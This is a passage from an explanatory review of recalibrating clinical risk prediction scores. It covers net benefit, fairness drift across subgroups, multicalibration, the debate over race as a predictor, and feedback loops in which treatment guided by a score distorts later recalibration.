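In the Tufts results, adding the multiplier to the intercept update removed harm more often than it produced benefit. At a threshold of half the event rate, the number of harmful pairs fell from 64 to 25. Beneficial pairs rose by 17 and neutral pairs, where using the model was no better or worse than treating everybody, rose by 22. At twice the event rate, there were 27 fewer harmful pairs, 9 more beneficial ones and 18 more neutral ones. When slopes are far below 1, logistic recalibration pulls predictions towards the average, so fewer patients end up on the far side of a threshold.

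In an invented example, two perfectly calibrated scores predict risk for the same 1,000 patients, 80 of whom would have the event. The risk threshold is 10%.

| | Predicted and true risks | Patients treated | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow score | 500 patients at 7%, 500 at 9% | 0 | 0 |
| Wide score | 800 patients at 5%, 200 at 20% | 200 | 0.022 |

The score with a narrow range of predictions changes no decisions. Recalibration can't fix this, because spreading the predictions further apart would make them wrong. Changing decisions would require a new predictor that separates patients better.

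Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, studied models that predict whether cancer will return within five years in patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. These predictions could guide the choice of chemotherapy after surgery. A model built on patients in Graz, Austria, was reasonably well calibrated at the Cleveland Clinic, but it gave nearly everyone there a risk between about 20% and 45%. Its net benefit was almost the same as that of treating everyone.

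Models built in Rotterdam and Yokohama gave patients at Johns Hopkins risks from about 30% to 90%, and they beat both defaults over a wide range of thresholds. The Graz model can't have been perfectly calibrated, since only 54% of the Cleveland patients were alive and free of cancer after five years and hardly any prediction was above 45%. But the narrow spread of its predictions is the likelier reason it was of so little use.

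### Correcting an error without knowing its cause

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, argue that recalibration can lead to worse decisions. In their example, researchers at Hospital A build a model to predict whether cancer will return. Hospital B finds the model miscalibrated because its own pathologists grade tumours differently, so it recalibrates the model. If most hospitals grade tumours as Hospital A does, the new version is worse than the original almost everywhere else. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's grading method, the new version will soon be worse there too.

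They therefore want researchers to find the cause of an error before correcting it. Knowing the cause can also help hospitals that have no data of their own. For instance, family history predicts prostate cancer more strongly in ordinary medical records than in research studies, because doctors tend to record only the striking cases. Any hospital that works from such records can use that finding.

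The objection is strongest when a hospital passes its corrected score on to others, or when its own practice is about to change. It is weaker when a hospital recalibrates for its own patients, checks the result regularly and sees no sign of a coming change. Finding the cause takes expertise and good data, as Swaminathan and colleagues acknowledge, and in the meantime patients would get probabilities that the hospital knows are wrong. Recalibration does outright harm in two of the five situations they describe for the two hospitals.

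### Missing trials

All the evidence so far comes from calculations. Net benefit is calculated as if doctors treat every patient above the threshold and none below it, but real doctors may ignore or overrule a score. A direct test would randomly assign hospitals to an old score or its recalibrated version and compare patient outcomes, but no trial of this kind appears to have been published. Even trials that compare using a score with not using one are rare, according to the Tufts report. The kidney injury trial in the veterans' hospitals did not test an updated model either.

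Researchers rarely calculate net benefit in heart surgery. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine-learning models in that field, concludes that most lack evidence that they would improve decisions. When researchers did calculate net benefit in a large national database, the advantage over the established score was modest.

The first worked example suggests why nobody has run the direct trial. Suppose the treatment halves the risk of the event. Hospitals using the old score would treat the 200 patients whose risk it overestimates and have about 18 events per 1,000 patients. Hospitals using the recalibrated score would treat nobody and have about 23. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take roughly 12,500 patients in each group, and more if the trial randomised whole hospitals. The recalibrated score would also appear to do worse on events alone, because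 its advantage is that 190 patients per 1,000 avoid an unneeded treatment. The trial would therefore have to measure side effects and costs as carefully as events.

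## Surgical complications: one correction for all patients, and its effect on subgroups

The observed-to-expected ratio, the calibration intercept and net benefit all average over every patient. A correction can therefore improve all three and still make predictions worse for one group. This matters for surgical complication scores because hospitals apply one model to women and men, patients of every race and many kinds of operation.

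### An average that fits neither group

Suppose a score predicts an 8% risk of a complication for each of 2,000 patients. One group of 1,000 has a true risk of 2%, and the other has a true risk of 6%. The score predicts 160 complications and 80 occur, so an intercept update subtracts 0.74 from every patient's predicted log-odds.

| | Lower-risk group | Higher-risk group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
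| True risk | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| Original prediction | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Prediction after the update | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio before | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio after | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The overall ratio is now 1, but the score predicts twice the true risk for one group and two-thirds of it for the other. If doctors give a preventive treatment to patients with a predicted risk above 5%, nobody gets it after the update, including the higher-risk group, who should. Net benefit rises from −0.011 to 0 for the whole population but falls from 0.011 to 0 for the higher-risk group.

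Logistic recalibration can't help here, and neither can a more flexible curve. Both use only the old prediction, which is 8% for everybody, so they must give everybody the same new prediction. The score needs information that distinguishes the groups.

*Same Hospital, Different Outcome* (2026) reports on 487 stroke patients in northern Israel. The model predicted 41 deaths in hospital and 41 patients died, as must happen when researchers test a logistic model on the same patients they used to fit it. But 31 Jewish patients died, compared with 25.4 predicted (observed-to-predicted ratio 1.22, confidence interval 0.86 to 1.73), and 10 Arab patients died, compared with 15.6 predicted (ratio 0.64, interval 0.35 to 1.19). Both intervals include 1, so chance may explain much of the difference.

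### Fairness drift in veterans' surgery

Fairness drift is a change over time in how much better a model performs for one group than for another. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for it in 1,739,666 operations at US Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained three random forests on operations from 2013 to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, and measured performance every quarter from 2014 to 2023. They based the predictors on a widely used American surgical risk calculator but did not use race or ethnicity.

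One version of each model never changed. The other was updated using the surveillance method that Davis's group had tested on kidney injury, which was applied to all patients together. The method could correct the intercept, apply logistic recalibration or apply a more flexible recalibration, but it could not refit the model. Over the decade it recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

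Davis and colleagues compared Black with White patients and women with men. They defined fairness as the gap between the two groups on each performance measure, with 0 as the ideal. The measures included the AUC, the observed-to-expected ratio, the average distance between predicted risk and observed frequency, and accuracy. Accuracy is the share of patients the model classifies correctly at a fixed threshold. Because the complications are uncommon, it mostly reflects how many patients without a complication fall below the threshold.

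Some gaps between subgroups exist even when a model is well calibrated. Women had fewer complications than men, so more of them fell below a common risk threshold. In 2013 the pneumonia model's accuracy was 9 percentage points higher for women than for men, but its sensitivity was 18 points lower. Calibration did not clearly differ by race or sex at the start. The table shows how the gaps changed.

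| Gap | Model never updated | Model updated on all patients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by race, pneumonia | Widened, as accuracy fell more for Black patients | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Accuracy by sex, readmission | Widened | Returned to near its 2013 size |
| Accuracy by sex, death | Widened | Widened less |
| Accuracy by sex, pneumonia | Widened | Widened about as much |
| Calibration by sex, pneumonia | Narrowed, as predictions for men got worse | Stayed stable, and was larger than without updating in later years |
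| Calibration by race, all three models | Mostly stable | Mostly stable |

Updating changed overall performance more than it changed the gaps between subgroups, and it widened some gaps while narrowing others. A gap is hard to interpret alone, as the pneumonia model shows. Without updating, the calibration gap between women and men shrank only because the predictions for men deteriorated. Updating improved calibration for both sexes, but more for men, so the gap was larger. Updating could also improve one measure while worsening another. It restored the readmission model's accuracy, but the model then identified a smaller share of readmissions than in 2013.

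Davis and colleagues think men benefited more from the pneumonia updates because men had 91% of the operations. Suppose a score overestimates the odds by 35% for men and is right for women, and the two sexes have similar risks. An intercept update fitted to this mix of patients would lower everyone's log-odds by about 0.27. That nearly corrects the predictions for men but makes the odds for women about 24% too low.

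The study is exploratory. The researchers tested many gaps without adjusting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance level of 1%. The results therefore show that updating on the whole population can widen or narrow gaps, but they are weaker evidence about any single gap. Other racial groups were too small to analyse.

### Children in Swedish intensive care

In Sweden, critically ill children go either to one of four specialised paediatric intensive care units or to a general unit. Engerström, Daham and colleagues (2026), in *Paediatric Index of Mortality 3 in Sweden*, tested a score that predicts death in intensive care on 19,183 admissions from 2016 to 2022, 452 of which ended in death. The AUC was 0.93, but the score predicted too many deaths. The ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.72 in the specialised units and 0.52 in the general ones.

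They estimated two corrections on a random 80% of the admissions and tested them on the rest. Logistic recalibration gave

new log-odds = −0.36 + 1.08 × old log-odds

which lowers a predicted risk of 24.5% to 17% and one of 1.2% to 0.6%. The other correction was refitting.

| Observed-to-expected ratio in the test admissions | Specialised units | General units |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.67 | 0.57 |
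| Logistic recalibration | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Refitting | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Refitting brought the two kinds of unit closer together, but the test set had only about 20 deaths in general units, so the confidence interval for the ratio of 0.96 is wide (0.59 to 1.49).

Even after refitting, the predictions fitted badly for high-risk children in general units, who died less often than predicted. Engerström and colleagues traced at least part of this to how transfers were recorded. The score predicts death in intensive care, so a child who moves to another intensive care unit should not count as a survivor of the first. The registry apparently recorded some of these children as ordinary discharges. When the researchers removed 417 admissions in which the child reached another unit within 12 hours of leaving, predicted deaths were closer to actual deaths.

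A separate constant for general units would have built this recording error into the score. It would also have prevented comparison with specialised units, just as local recalibration prevents comparison between hospitals. This supports the argument of Swaminathan and colleagues that researchers should look for the cause of an error before recalibrating. They criticise recalibrations of the Framingham heart disease score, which overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. The researchers who recalibrated it replaced the average risk factors and the event rate with each group's own, but did not discuss why the score was wrong for those groups.

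### Separate corrections for each group

The simplest remedy is a separate intercept for each group. In the invented example, subtracting 1.45 from the log-odds of the lower-risk group and 0.31 from those of the higher-risk group makes both predictions correct. However, separate intercepts can reverse the risk ranking of patients from different groups, just as separate hospital corrections can for patients from different hospitals.

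Each group's intercept must also be estimated from that group's own events. About 100 deaths give a rough correction, which means 5,000 patients in a group with 2% mortality. In the veterans' data, women had about 3,700 operations and fewer than 40 deaths a quarter. In smaller studies it is hard even to tell whether a group needs a correction. Hall, Warzecha and colleagues (2026), in *Preoperative Mortality Risk Prediction and Equity*, found that 2 of 61 Black patients died within 30 days of high-risk surgery, compared with 4 of 348 White patients. The rate was nearly three times as high among Black patients, but if the true rates were equal, at least two of the six deaths would still be among Black patients about one time in five.

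Group-wise recalibration, or multicalibration, handles many overlapping groups at once. It works as follows:

1. Define the groups, such as women, Asian patients and Asian women, and divide each into bands of predicted risk.
2. In each band of each group, compare the average prediction with the observed frequency.
3. Where they differ by more than a set tolerance, shift the predictions, unless the band has too few patients.
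4. Repeat until no difference exceeds the tolerance, because correcting one group can disturb another that overlaps with it.

*Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration* (Barda, Yona and colleagues, 2021) tested an algorithm of this family on scores for cardiovascular disease and bone fractures, each in more than a million patients. Both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. The algorithm reduced the variance in average error between groups by 98.8% for the cardiovascular score and 94.3% for the fracture score. *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (Kapash, Barda and colleagues, 2025) applied a related method to patients who differed from those used for the correction, and the variance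 still fell by 70.7% on average.

The gains are smaller with less data. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) tested multicalibration on models that predict which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. The table shows the average calibration error within groups defined by race or ethnicity combined with gender.

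| | No correction | Race, ethnicity and gender corrected separately | Combinations corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult hospital, 160,016 visits | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| Children's hospital, 22,222 visits | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |

The AUC for all patients stayed within 0.01 of its original value, but the error in new patients was still six to eight times the tolerance of 0.01. The algorithm ignored only groups smaller than 0.1% of the sample. At the children's hospital, that is about 11 visits, far too few to estimate a risk to within one percentage point.

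Group-specific corrections may also fail to work in other patients. In Singapore, separate correction factors for each sex and ethnic group improved an American heart risk score in the cohort used to derive them. In a second cohort, *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* still found errors in the corrected score for Chinese men, Chinese women and Malay women.

Calibrating every group can also prevent other kinds of equality, such as equal miss rates, when the groups' risks differ. If the correct predictions are 2% for one group and 6% for the other, and doctors treat patients above 5%, they treat everyone in the higher-risk group and nobody in the lower-risk group. They then miss every lower-risk patient who goes on to have a complication. Equal miss rates would require a different threshold for each group or less accurate predictions. Lett and colleagues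 suggest putting calibration first when staff use the predictions to set priorities, and miss rates first when the main danger is sending a sick patient home.

Correcting an overestimate can also reduce the care a group receives. At the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, a model flags patients who may be malnourished so that a dietitian can see them. Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024) found in *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* that it overestimated risk, especially for women (calibration intercept −1.49, against −0.88 for men). Logistic recalibration brought the intercepts to −0.11 for women and 0 for men. But the share of malnourished patients the model flagged fell from 75% to 35%, and after recalibration it was only 27% among women. A lower cut-off should recover many of the missed patients, so a hospital that recalibrates a model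 needs to review its cut-off at the same time.

### Adding predictors or changing their weights

A new predictor can explain why two groups with the same score have different risks. If the higher-risk group in the invented example were frailer, adding frailty would distinguish between individual patients as well as between groups. The drawback is that hospitals must collect more data. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons (2020), which runs the main American heart surgery registry, already had a frailty measure, but hospitals did not record it consistently. The society also planned to add a measure of neighbourhood deprivation. Such measures assign everyone in an area the same value, so they can be wrong for an individual.

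Sometimes the weights differ between groups. The GRACE 2.0 score predicts death in hospital after one type of heart attack or threatened heart attack. It underestimated the risk for women, probably because the same clinical features carry different weight in women and men, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Sex-Specific Evaluation and Redevelopment of GRACE Score in NSTE-ACS* (2022). As a result, it placed too many women in the low-to-intermediate group, for which the score does not indicate early invasive treatment. GRACE 3.0, which accounts for sex differences, moved women towards the high-risk group and men away from it. In patients not used to develop it, its AUC was 0.91 for men and 0.87 for women. A separate intercept for women could have corrected their average risk, but it would not have changed how the score ranked them relative to each other.

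### The dispute over race

Risk scores commonly use sex as a predictor, and SCORE2 has separate models for men and women. Using race is much more contentious. In 2020 the chairman of the US House Ways and Means Committee asked the Society of Thoracic Surgeons to reconsider using race in its risk calculator. He argued that race has no biological definition, and that higher predicted risks could lead doctors to offer Black patients less aggressive treatment. Critics had pointed to a low-risk bypass patient whose predicted risk of death was 0.492% if White and 0.586% if Black. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* (2026) suggests that race may also stand in for unmeasured social conditions, so that the predictions reflect inequity rather than anything intrinsic to the patient.

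The society replied that without race, some of its models would underestimate Black patients' risks, even after allowing for low income. Surgeons would then knowingly give these patients risk figures that were too low when asking for consent. Hospitals with many Black patients would appear to have more deaths than expected, and might respond by accepting fewer of these patients. The society also called the difference between 0.492% and 0.586% far too small to affect a decision about surgery.

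These two arguments conflict, since a difference too small to influence a decision is also a small error in a consent discussion. They could both hold if race matters more in the society's other models, but its letter gives no figures for the miscalibration. The point about hospital comparisons is stronger, because small errors in the same direction add up over many patients. Yet if Black patients die more often partly because their care is worse, a model that includes race counts those deaths as expected and hides the worse care. The registry contains only patients who had an operation, so it cannot show whether the calculator has steered anyone away from surgery.

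PREVENT, the American heart score, leaves out race. Its developers were concerned that readers might take a race term to imply a biological difference. A physician writing in Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) welcomes the change as a gain for equity. Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026) describes PREVENT as better calibrated than the older Pooled Cohort Equations in every demographic subgroup. However, PREVENT also uses newer data, so this comparison doesn't show the effect of removing race alone.

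*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) reports that 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients had a cardiovascular event over three years. Removing race from the model would lower the prediction for a typical Black patient by about 3 percentage points. The other predictors therefore account for most of the 15-point difference, but leaving out race would still underestimate risk for Black patients, who had the most events.

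Whether a higher predicted risk helps or harms a group depends on how doctors use it. It might discourage an operation, but it can also give patients access to a screening test. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer* found that removing race and ethnicity made a screening model less accurate and substantially reduced the number of African Americans eligible for screening. When the researchers kept the more accurate model and changed the eligibility rule, more African Americans qualified and nobody lost eligibility.

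## Preventive treatment: recalibrating a score that changes the outcomes it predicts

Every correction so far has treated new patients' outcomes as evidence of their risk. This goes wrong when doctors use the score to prevent the outcome. If a patient scores high and a doctor prescribes a drug that prevents a heart attack, the prediction looks too high in the records. If this happens often enough, the observed-to-expected ratio falls below 1, and recalibration lowers the predictions that led to the treatment.

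### A correct score that looks wrong

Suppose a group of patients has a 10% risk of a heart attack without treatment. A drug halves the risk, and doctors prescribe it to anyone with a predicted risk of at least 8%. The score correctly predicts 10%, so doctors treat the whole group and 5% have a heart attack. An intercept update then subtracts 0.75 from the log-odds, which lowers the prediction to 5%. Doctors stop prescribing, the risk returns to 10%, and the next update raises the prediction back to 10%.

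| Period | Predicted risk | Treatment | Heart attacks per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Yes | 50 |
| 2 | 5% | No | 100 |
| 3 | 10% | Yes | 50 |
| 4 | 5% | No | 100 |

With 1,000 patients in each period, the updated score leads to 300 heart attacks. Without the update there would have been 200, although at every calibration check the original score would have predicted twice as many heart attacks as occurred.

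More data doesn't solve the problem. If the hospital recalibrates on all its patients so far, including untreated ones from before it used the score, the prediction settles near the 8% threshold. The prediction falls whenever doctors treat the group and rises whenever they don't, and in the long run they treat the group in about two periods out of five.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh warned in 2019 that prognostic models would become victims of their own success, and proposed including treatments in the models. In *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues agree about the danger but think that including treatments is not enough. They argue that a score used to guide treatment should estimate the risk if doctors do not intervene. Ordinary regression can't estimate this reliably, because doctors start and stop treatments in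 response to changes in the patient's health.

### What an updated score estimates

Liley, Emerson and colleagues set out the problem formally in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020). The first score estimates the risk of patients whose doctors had no score. Its replacement estimates the risk of patients whose doctors acted on the first score. Once the replacement is in use, doctors act on its predictions instead, so its estimates describe a situation that no longer exists.

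Let h(z) be a patient's actual risk after doctors respond to a predicted risk of z. If each new score fits its data perfectly, then

new prediction = h(old prediction)

A higher prediction leads to more treatment, so h falls as z rises, and exactly one prediction reproduces itself. Liley and colleagues prove that if the slope of h at that prediction is −1 or steeper, repeated updating ends up alternating between two values unless it starts exactly there. If doctors' responses lower risk only gradually as the prediction rises, the predictions converge.

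Suppose doctors treat more intensively as predicted risk rises, so that the actual risk is 10% minus half the predicted risk. With repeated recalibration, the prediction goes from 10% to 5%, 7.5% and 6.25%, and eventually settles at about 6.7%. The score is then calibrated, because patients with a predicted risk of 6.7% have an actual risk of 6.7%. But these patients were better off under the first score, when a prediction of 10% led to enough treatment to bring their risk down to 5%. The theorem doesn't cover the 8% threshold, because it assumes that actual risk changes smoothly with the prediction. At the threshold, actual risk drops from 10% to 5%, so no prediction equals the risk that results from it.

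The proof assumes that each score is estimated without error, that the patient population and the disease don't change, that each update uses only the latest data, and that each round has new patients. Because the problem arises even without estimation error, larger samples and better algorithms can't remove it. Liley and colleagues construct a case in which the fitting method improves at each update while the predictions become less accurate.

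Refitting can do more damage than an intercept update, because it can distort individual coefficients, which an intercept update leaves unchanged. In another of their examples, a score shows that a drug raises the chance of an emergency admission, so doctors take patients off it. Analysts then refit the score using prescriptions recorded before the change and admissions recorded after it. The drug's coefficient shrinks, so the drug looks safer than it is.

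### Predictions that come true

The opposite happens when doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a score for six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, and then treats only patients with a good predicted outcome. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most. With invented numbers for 1,000 patients:

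| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| Predicted survival | 60% | 40% |
| Survival when everyone had radiotherapy | 60% | 40% |
| Survival when only the first group has it | 60% | 20% |

The new policy leads to 100 more deaths within six months, yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups now differ more. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that such cases can occur without extreme treatment effects and that the AUC can rise by more than 0.1.

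A calibration check reveals the change at first, because the score predicts 500 survivors and only 400 patients survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their simple setting, a score that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference. A harmful score therefore loses its calibration, but recalibrating it hides the harm. In this example, logistic recalibration with a multiplier of 2.2 would fit the new outcomes exactly. The score would then correctly predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the hospital would have even more reason not to treat them.

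Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give a similar hypothetical example with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts 9% survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital refuses ECMO when predicted survival is below 10%, and the patient dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0%. In the heart attack example, withdrawing the drug exposes the mistake in the next period, but here no later patient in the group gets ECMO, so the data can never show whether it would have helped, even if the technology improves. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that such predictions prevent learning even when they don't change the outcome.

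When doctors treat high-risk patients, the AUC can mislead in the other direction. Suppose that, without treatment, 500 patients have a 20% risk of an event and another 500 have a 5% risk. Giving the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk prevents 50 events, but the AUC drops from 0.67 to 0.59 because the two groups' risks are now closer together. Withdrawing the score because its AUC fell would take away that benefit.

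### Falling heart disease in English primary care

In cardiovascular prevention, a score can overestimate risk because the disease has become less common or because treatment is working. Recalibration is right in the first case but can be harmful in the second. In *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions*, Pate, van Staa and Emsley (2020) tried to separate the two using English general practice records of 3,855,660 people from 1998 to 2015. None of them was taking statins at the start. The researchers used QRISK3's risk factors to fit a model of five-year risk to people who entered the study before 2010, then tested it on those who entered later.

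The model was well calibrated for the earlier group but substantially overestimated risk in the later one. Adding each person's entry date as a predictor removed most of the error. Each yearly version of QRISK pools many years of data and assumes that incidence stayed constant throughout.

If statins had caused the decline, a model that included the trend would lower people's predicted risks and make many of them ineligible for the drugs that had protected them. Pate and colleagues therefore used a marginal structural model. This method reweights the data so that starting a statin no longer depends on how a person's recorded health changed during follow-up, then estimates everyone's risk without statins. The table shows the average predicted five-year risk in the later group.

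| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Without the trend | 1.28% | 1.91% |
| With the trend | 0.83% | 1.27% |
| Without the trend, assuming no statins | 1.29% | 1.94% |
| With the trend, assuming no statins | 0.86% | 1.31% |

The trend lowered predicted risk by about a third whether or not the model allowed for statins, so statins started during follow-up were not the main cause. A rough calculation supports this. About 1 to 2% of people started statins each year, and statins cut their event rate by 20 to 30%. At the higher rate of starting, people would spend on average about 5% of a five-year follow-up on statins. Even if those who started had four times the average risk, statins would reduce events by about 5%.

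The study does not rule out other treatments, such as blood pressure drugs, or changes in how doctors record disease. Pate and colleagues want other researchers to confirm the result in a different database before anyone changes the scores used in practice. An earlier study by the same group, *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, looked at patients with a ten-year risk of at least 10% in 2016, the threshold for statins. It found that including the trend would move 62% of the women and 51% of the men below the threshold. In England this could affect almost 4 million people.

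QRISK3 also has an error in the other direction. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*, point out that its developers ignored statins started during follow-up. Someone may have a low predicted risk because similar people later took statins, so the score, like SCORE2, can understate the risk of going without them. This error was small on average in Pate and colleagues' data, as the table shows, but the average age in the later group was only 37, and the error would be larger among the older people for whom doctors consider statins.

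### Predicting risk with and without treatment

A score that guides treatment should ideally give the patient's risk both with and without the treatment, which is called prediction under intervention. Adding treatment to an ordinary score as a risk factor doesn't achieve this. Van Geloven and colleagues show this with PREDICT, a New Zealand score for five-year cardiovascular risk. It gives a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs a risk of 15%, which drops to 11% if her doctor enters that she doesn't take them. The drop occurs because people on these drugs tend to have other health problems that the score leaves out, such as a history of high blood pressure. A score built only on untreated people has the same weakness, since they tend to be healthier than treated people.

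The usual solution is to fix the treatment coefficient at a value from randomised trials, but this can go wrong when a patient returns for another visit. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose three models that estimate ten-year cardiovascular risk under different treatments and stay consistent across visits. They used British general practice records of two million men and two million women, building the models on half of the data and testing them on the other half.

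Their example is Jane, a 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. She starts blood pressure drugs, and three months later her pressure is 120.

| Model | First visit, without drugs | First visit, with drugs | Three months later, without drugs | Three months later, with drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 15.32% | 17.68% | | |
| Drug effect fixed from trials | 17.25% | 12.79% | 14.96% | 11.05% |
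| Same, using blood pressure before treatment | 17.54% | 13.01% | 17.54% | 13.01% |

The second model counts the benefit of the drugs twice at the later visit, once through the treatment itself and once through the lower blood pressure. It could make Jane appear to need the drugs less because they are working. The third model avoids this by still using her pre-treatment blood pressure.

Keeping a pre-treatment value for every risk factor becomes impractical when there are many possible treatments. A second proposal therefore estimates each treatment's effect through the changes it causes in blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index. Fixing these effects raised the average prediction error from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points. The third proposal brings the error back to 0.1 points by using an ordinary score at the first visit and trial-based effects for later changes. It gives Jane an initial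 risk of 16.88%, which would fall to 10.74% if drugs lowered her blood pressure to 120, and to 6.22% if all three risk factors reached healthy levels.

These accuracy figures depend on the assumed treatment effects, because Sperrin and colleagues used the same effects to work out when people would have had events under each treatment plan. In a separate check that reweighted people who kept to one plan, the last model was miscalibrated. That check is unreliable too, because a few people had extremely large weights and the estimated treatment effects were in the wrong direction. The last model also needs every patient's values from the first visit, and it is unclear how to keep its predictions consistent when developers update it.

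Knowing the treatment effect makes it possible to recalibrate without the cycle in the heart attack example. For treated patients, the intercept update becomes

logit(p′) = a + L + log(odds ratio of the treatment)

where L is the log-odds without treatment. The drug lowers the log-odds by 0.75, so the expected risk with treatment is 5%. That matches the observed 5%, so a is 0 and the score stays the same. If only 4% had heart attacks, a would be −0.23 and the untreated risk 8.1%, so doctors would continue the treatment. But an error in the assumed drug effect would go into the constant. If the drug only lowered the risk to 7%, the update would put the untreated risk at 13.7% instead of 10%. Trials usually report an average effect, while the formula needs the effect among patients with the same risk factors, and on the odds scale these generally differ.

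### A group whose care the score does not influence

Liley and colleagues also propose leaving a random group of patients unscored and updating the model using only their outcomes. This needs no assumption about how well the treatment works, and comparing the group with scored patients also shows whether the score helps. The group must be chosen at random, and doctors must not learn its members' scores from elsewhere. If doctors still treat some of these patients on their own judgment, the updated model estimates risk under ordinary care, not risk without treatment.

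The ethical problem is that these patients lose any benefit of the score. In the heart attack example, a rough intercept update needs about 100 events. A group of 1,000 patients without the drug would provide them, but the drug would have prevented about 50 of those heart attacks. Withholding a treatment that doctors already know works is hard to justify. Withholding the score is easier to justify when nobody knows whether acting on it helps. Hospitals can then be randomised to use the score or not, although Balcarcel and colleagues warn that the score may be out of date by the time such a trial ends.

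Liley and colleagues also suggest keeping the old score and adding the new one as a second step. Doctors would treat the group because the old score predicts 10%, then read the new prediction of 5% as the risk that remains after treatment, so they would not withdraw the drug. However, treatments can accumulate without a limit on their cost, and hospitals have to maintain every earlier score.

These remedies all require someone to notice the problem. Recording how often doctors follow the score's recommendations helps, because a ratio below 1 is more likely to reflect prevention if they usually do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise the FDA's principles for planned changes to medical software because the monitoring described in those principles focuses mostly on predictive performance. A plan that only required a ratio near 1 would allow the update that withdrew the drug in the heart attack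 example.

### When the problem is small

The effect depends on how many patients are treated because of the score and how well the treatment works. If a fifth of high-risk patients start a drug that cuts their risk by a quarter, an untreated risk of 10% appears in the data as 9.5%. Recalibrating on that figure does little harm unless the treatment threshold lies between 9.5% and 10%. Balcarcel and colleagues consider the danger greatest when the outcome comes long after the prediction, because doctors then have more opportunity to intervene.

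The problem is also small if a score is used only to compare hospitals. The comparison needs the risk under usual care, including the usual treatments, and the registry records outcomes under that care. If every hospital becomes better at preventing kidney injury, a national recalibration lowers the expected number of injuries for all of them, but a hospital that prevents more injuries than the others still does better than expected.

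Liley and colleagues consider ordinary updating appropriate for EuroSCORE II when surgeons use it to tell patients their risk and not to decide whether to operate. But van Geloven and colleagues note that the original EuroSCORE was also proposed as an aid to that decision. EuroSCORE data include only people who had surgery, so they can't show what would have happened without it. If surgeons turn away high-risk patients unless they seem unusually fit, the high-risk patients who do have surgery will survive more often than the score predicts. Recalibration would then make the operation look safer for the kind of patient surgeons had been turning away.
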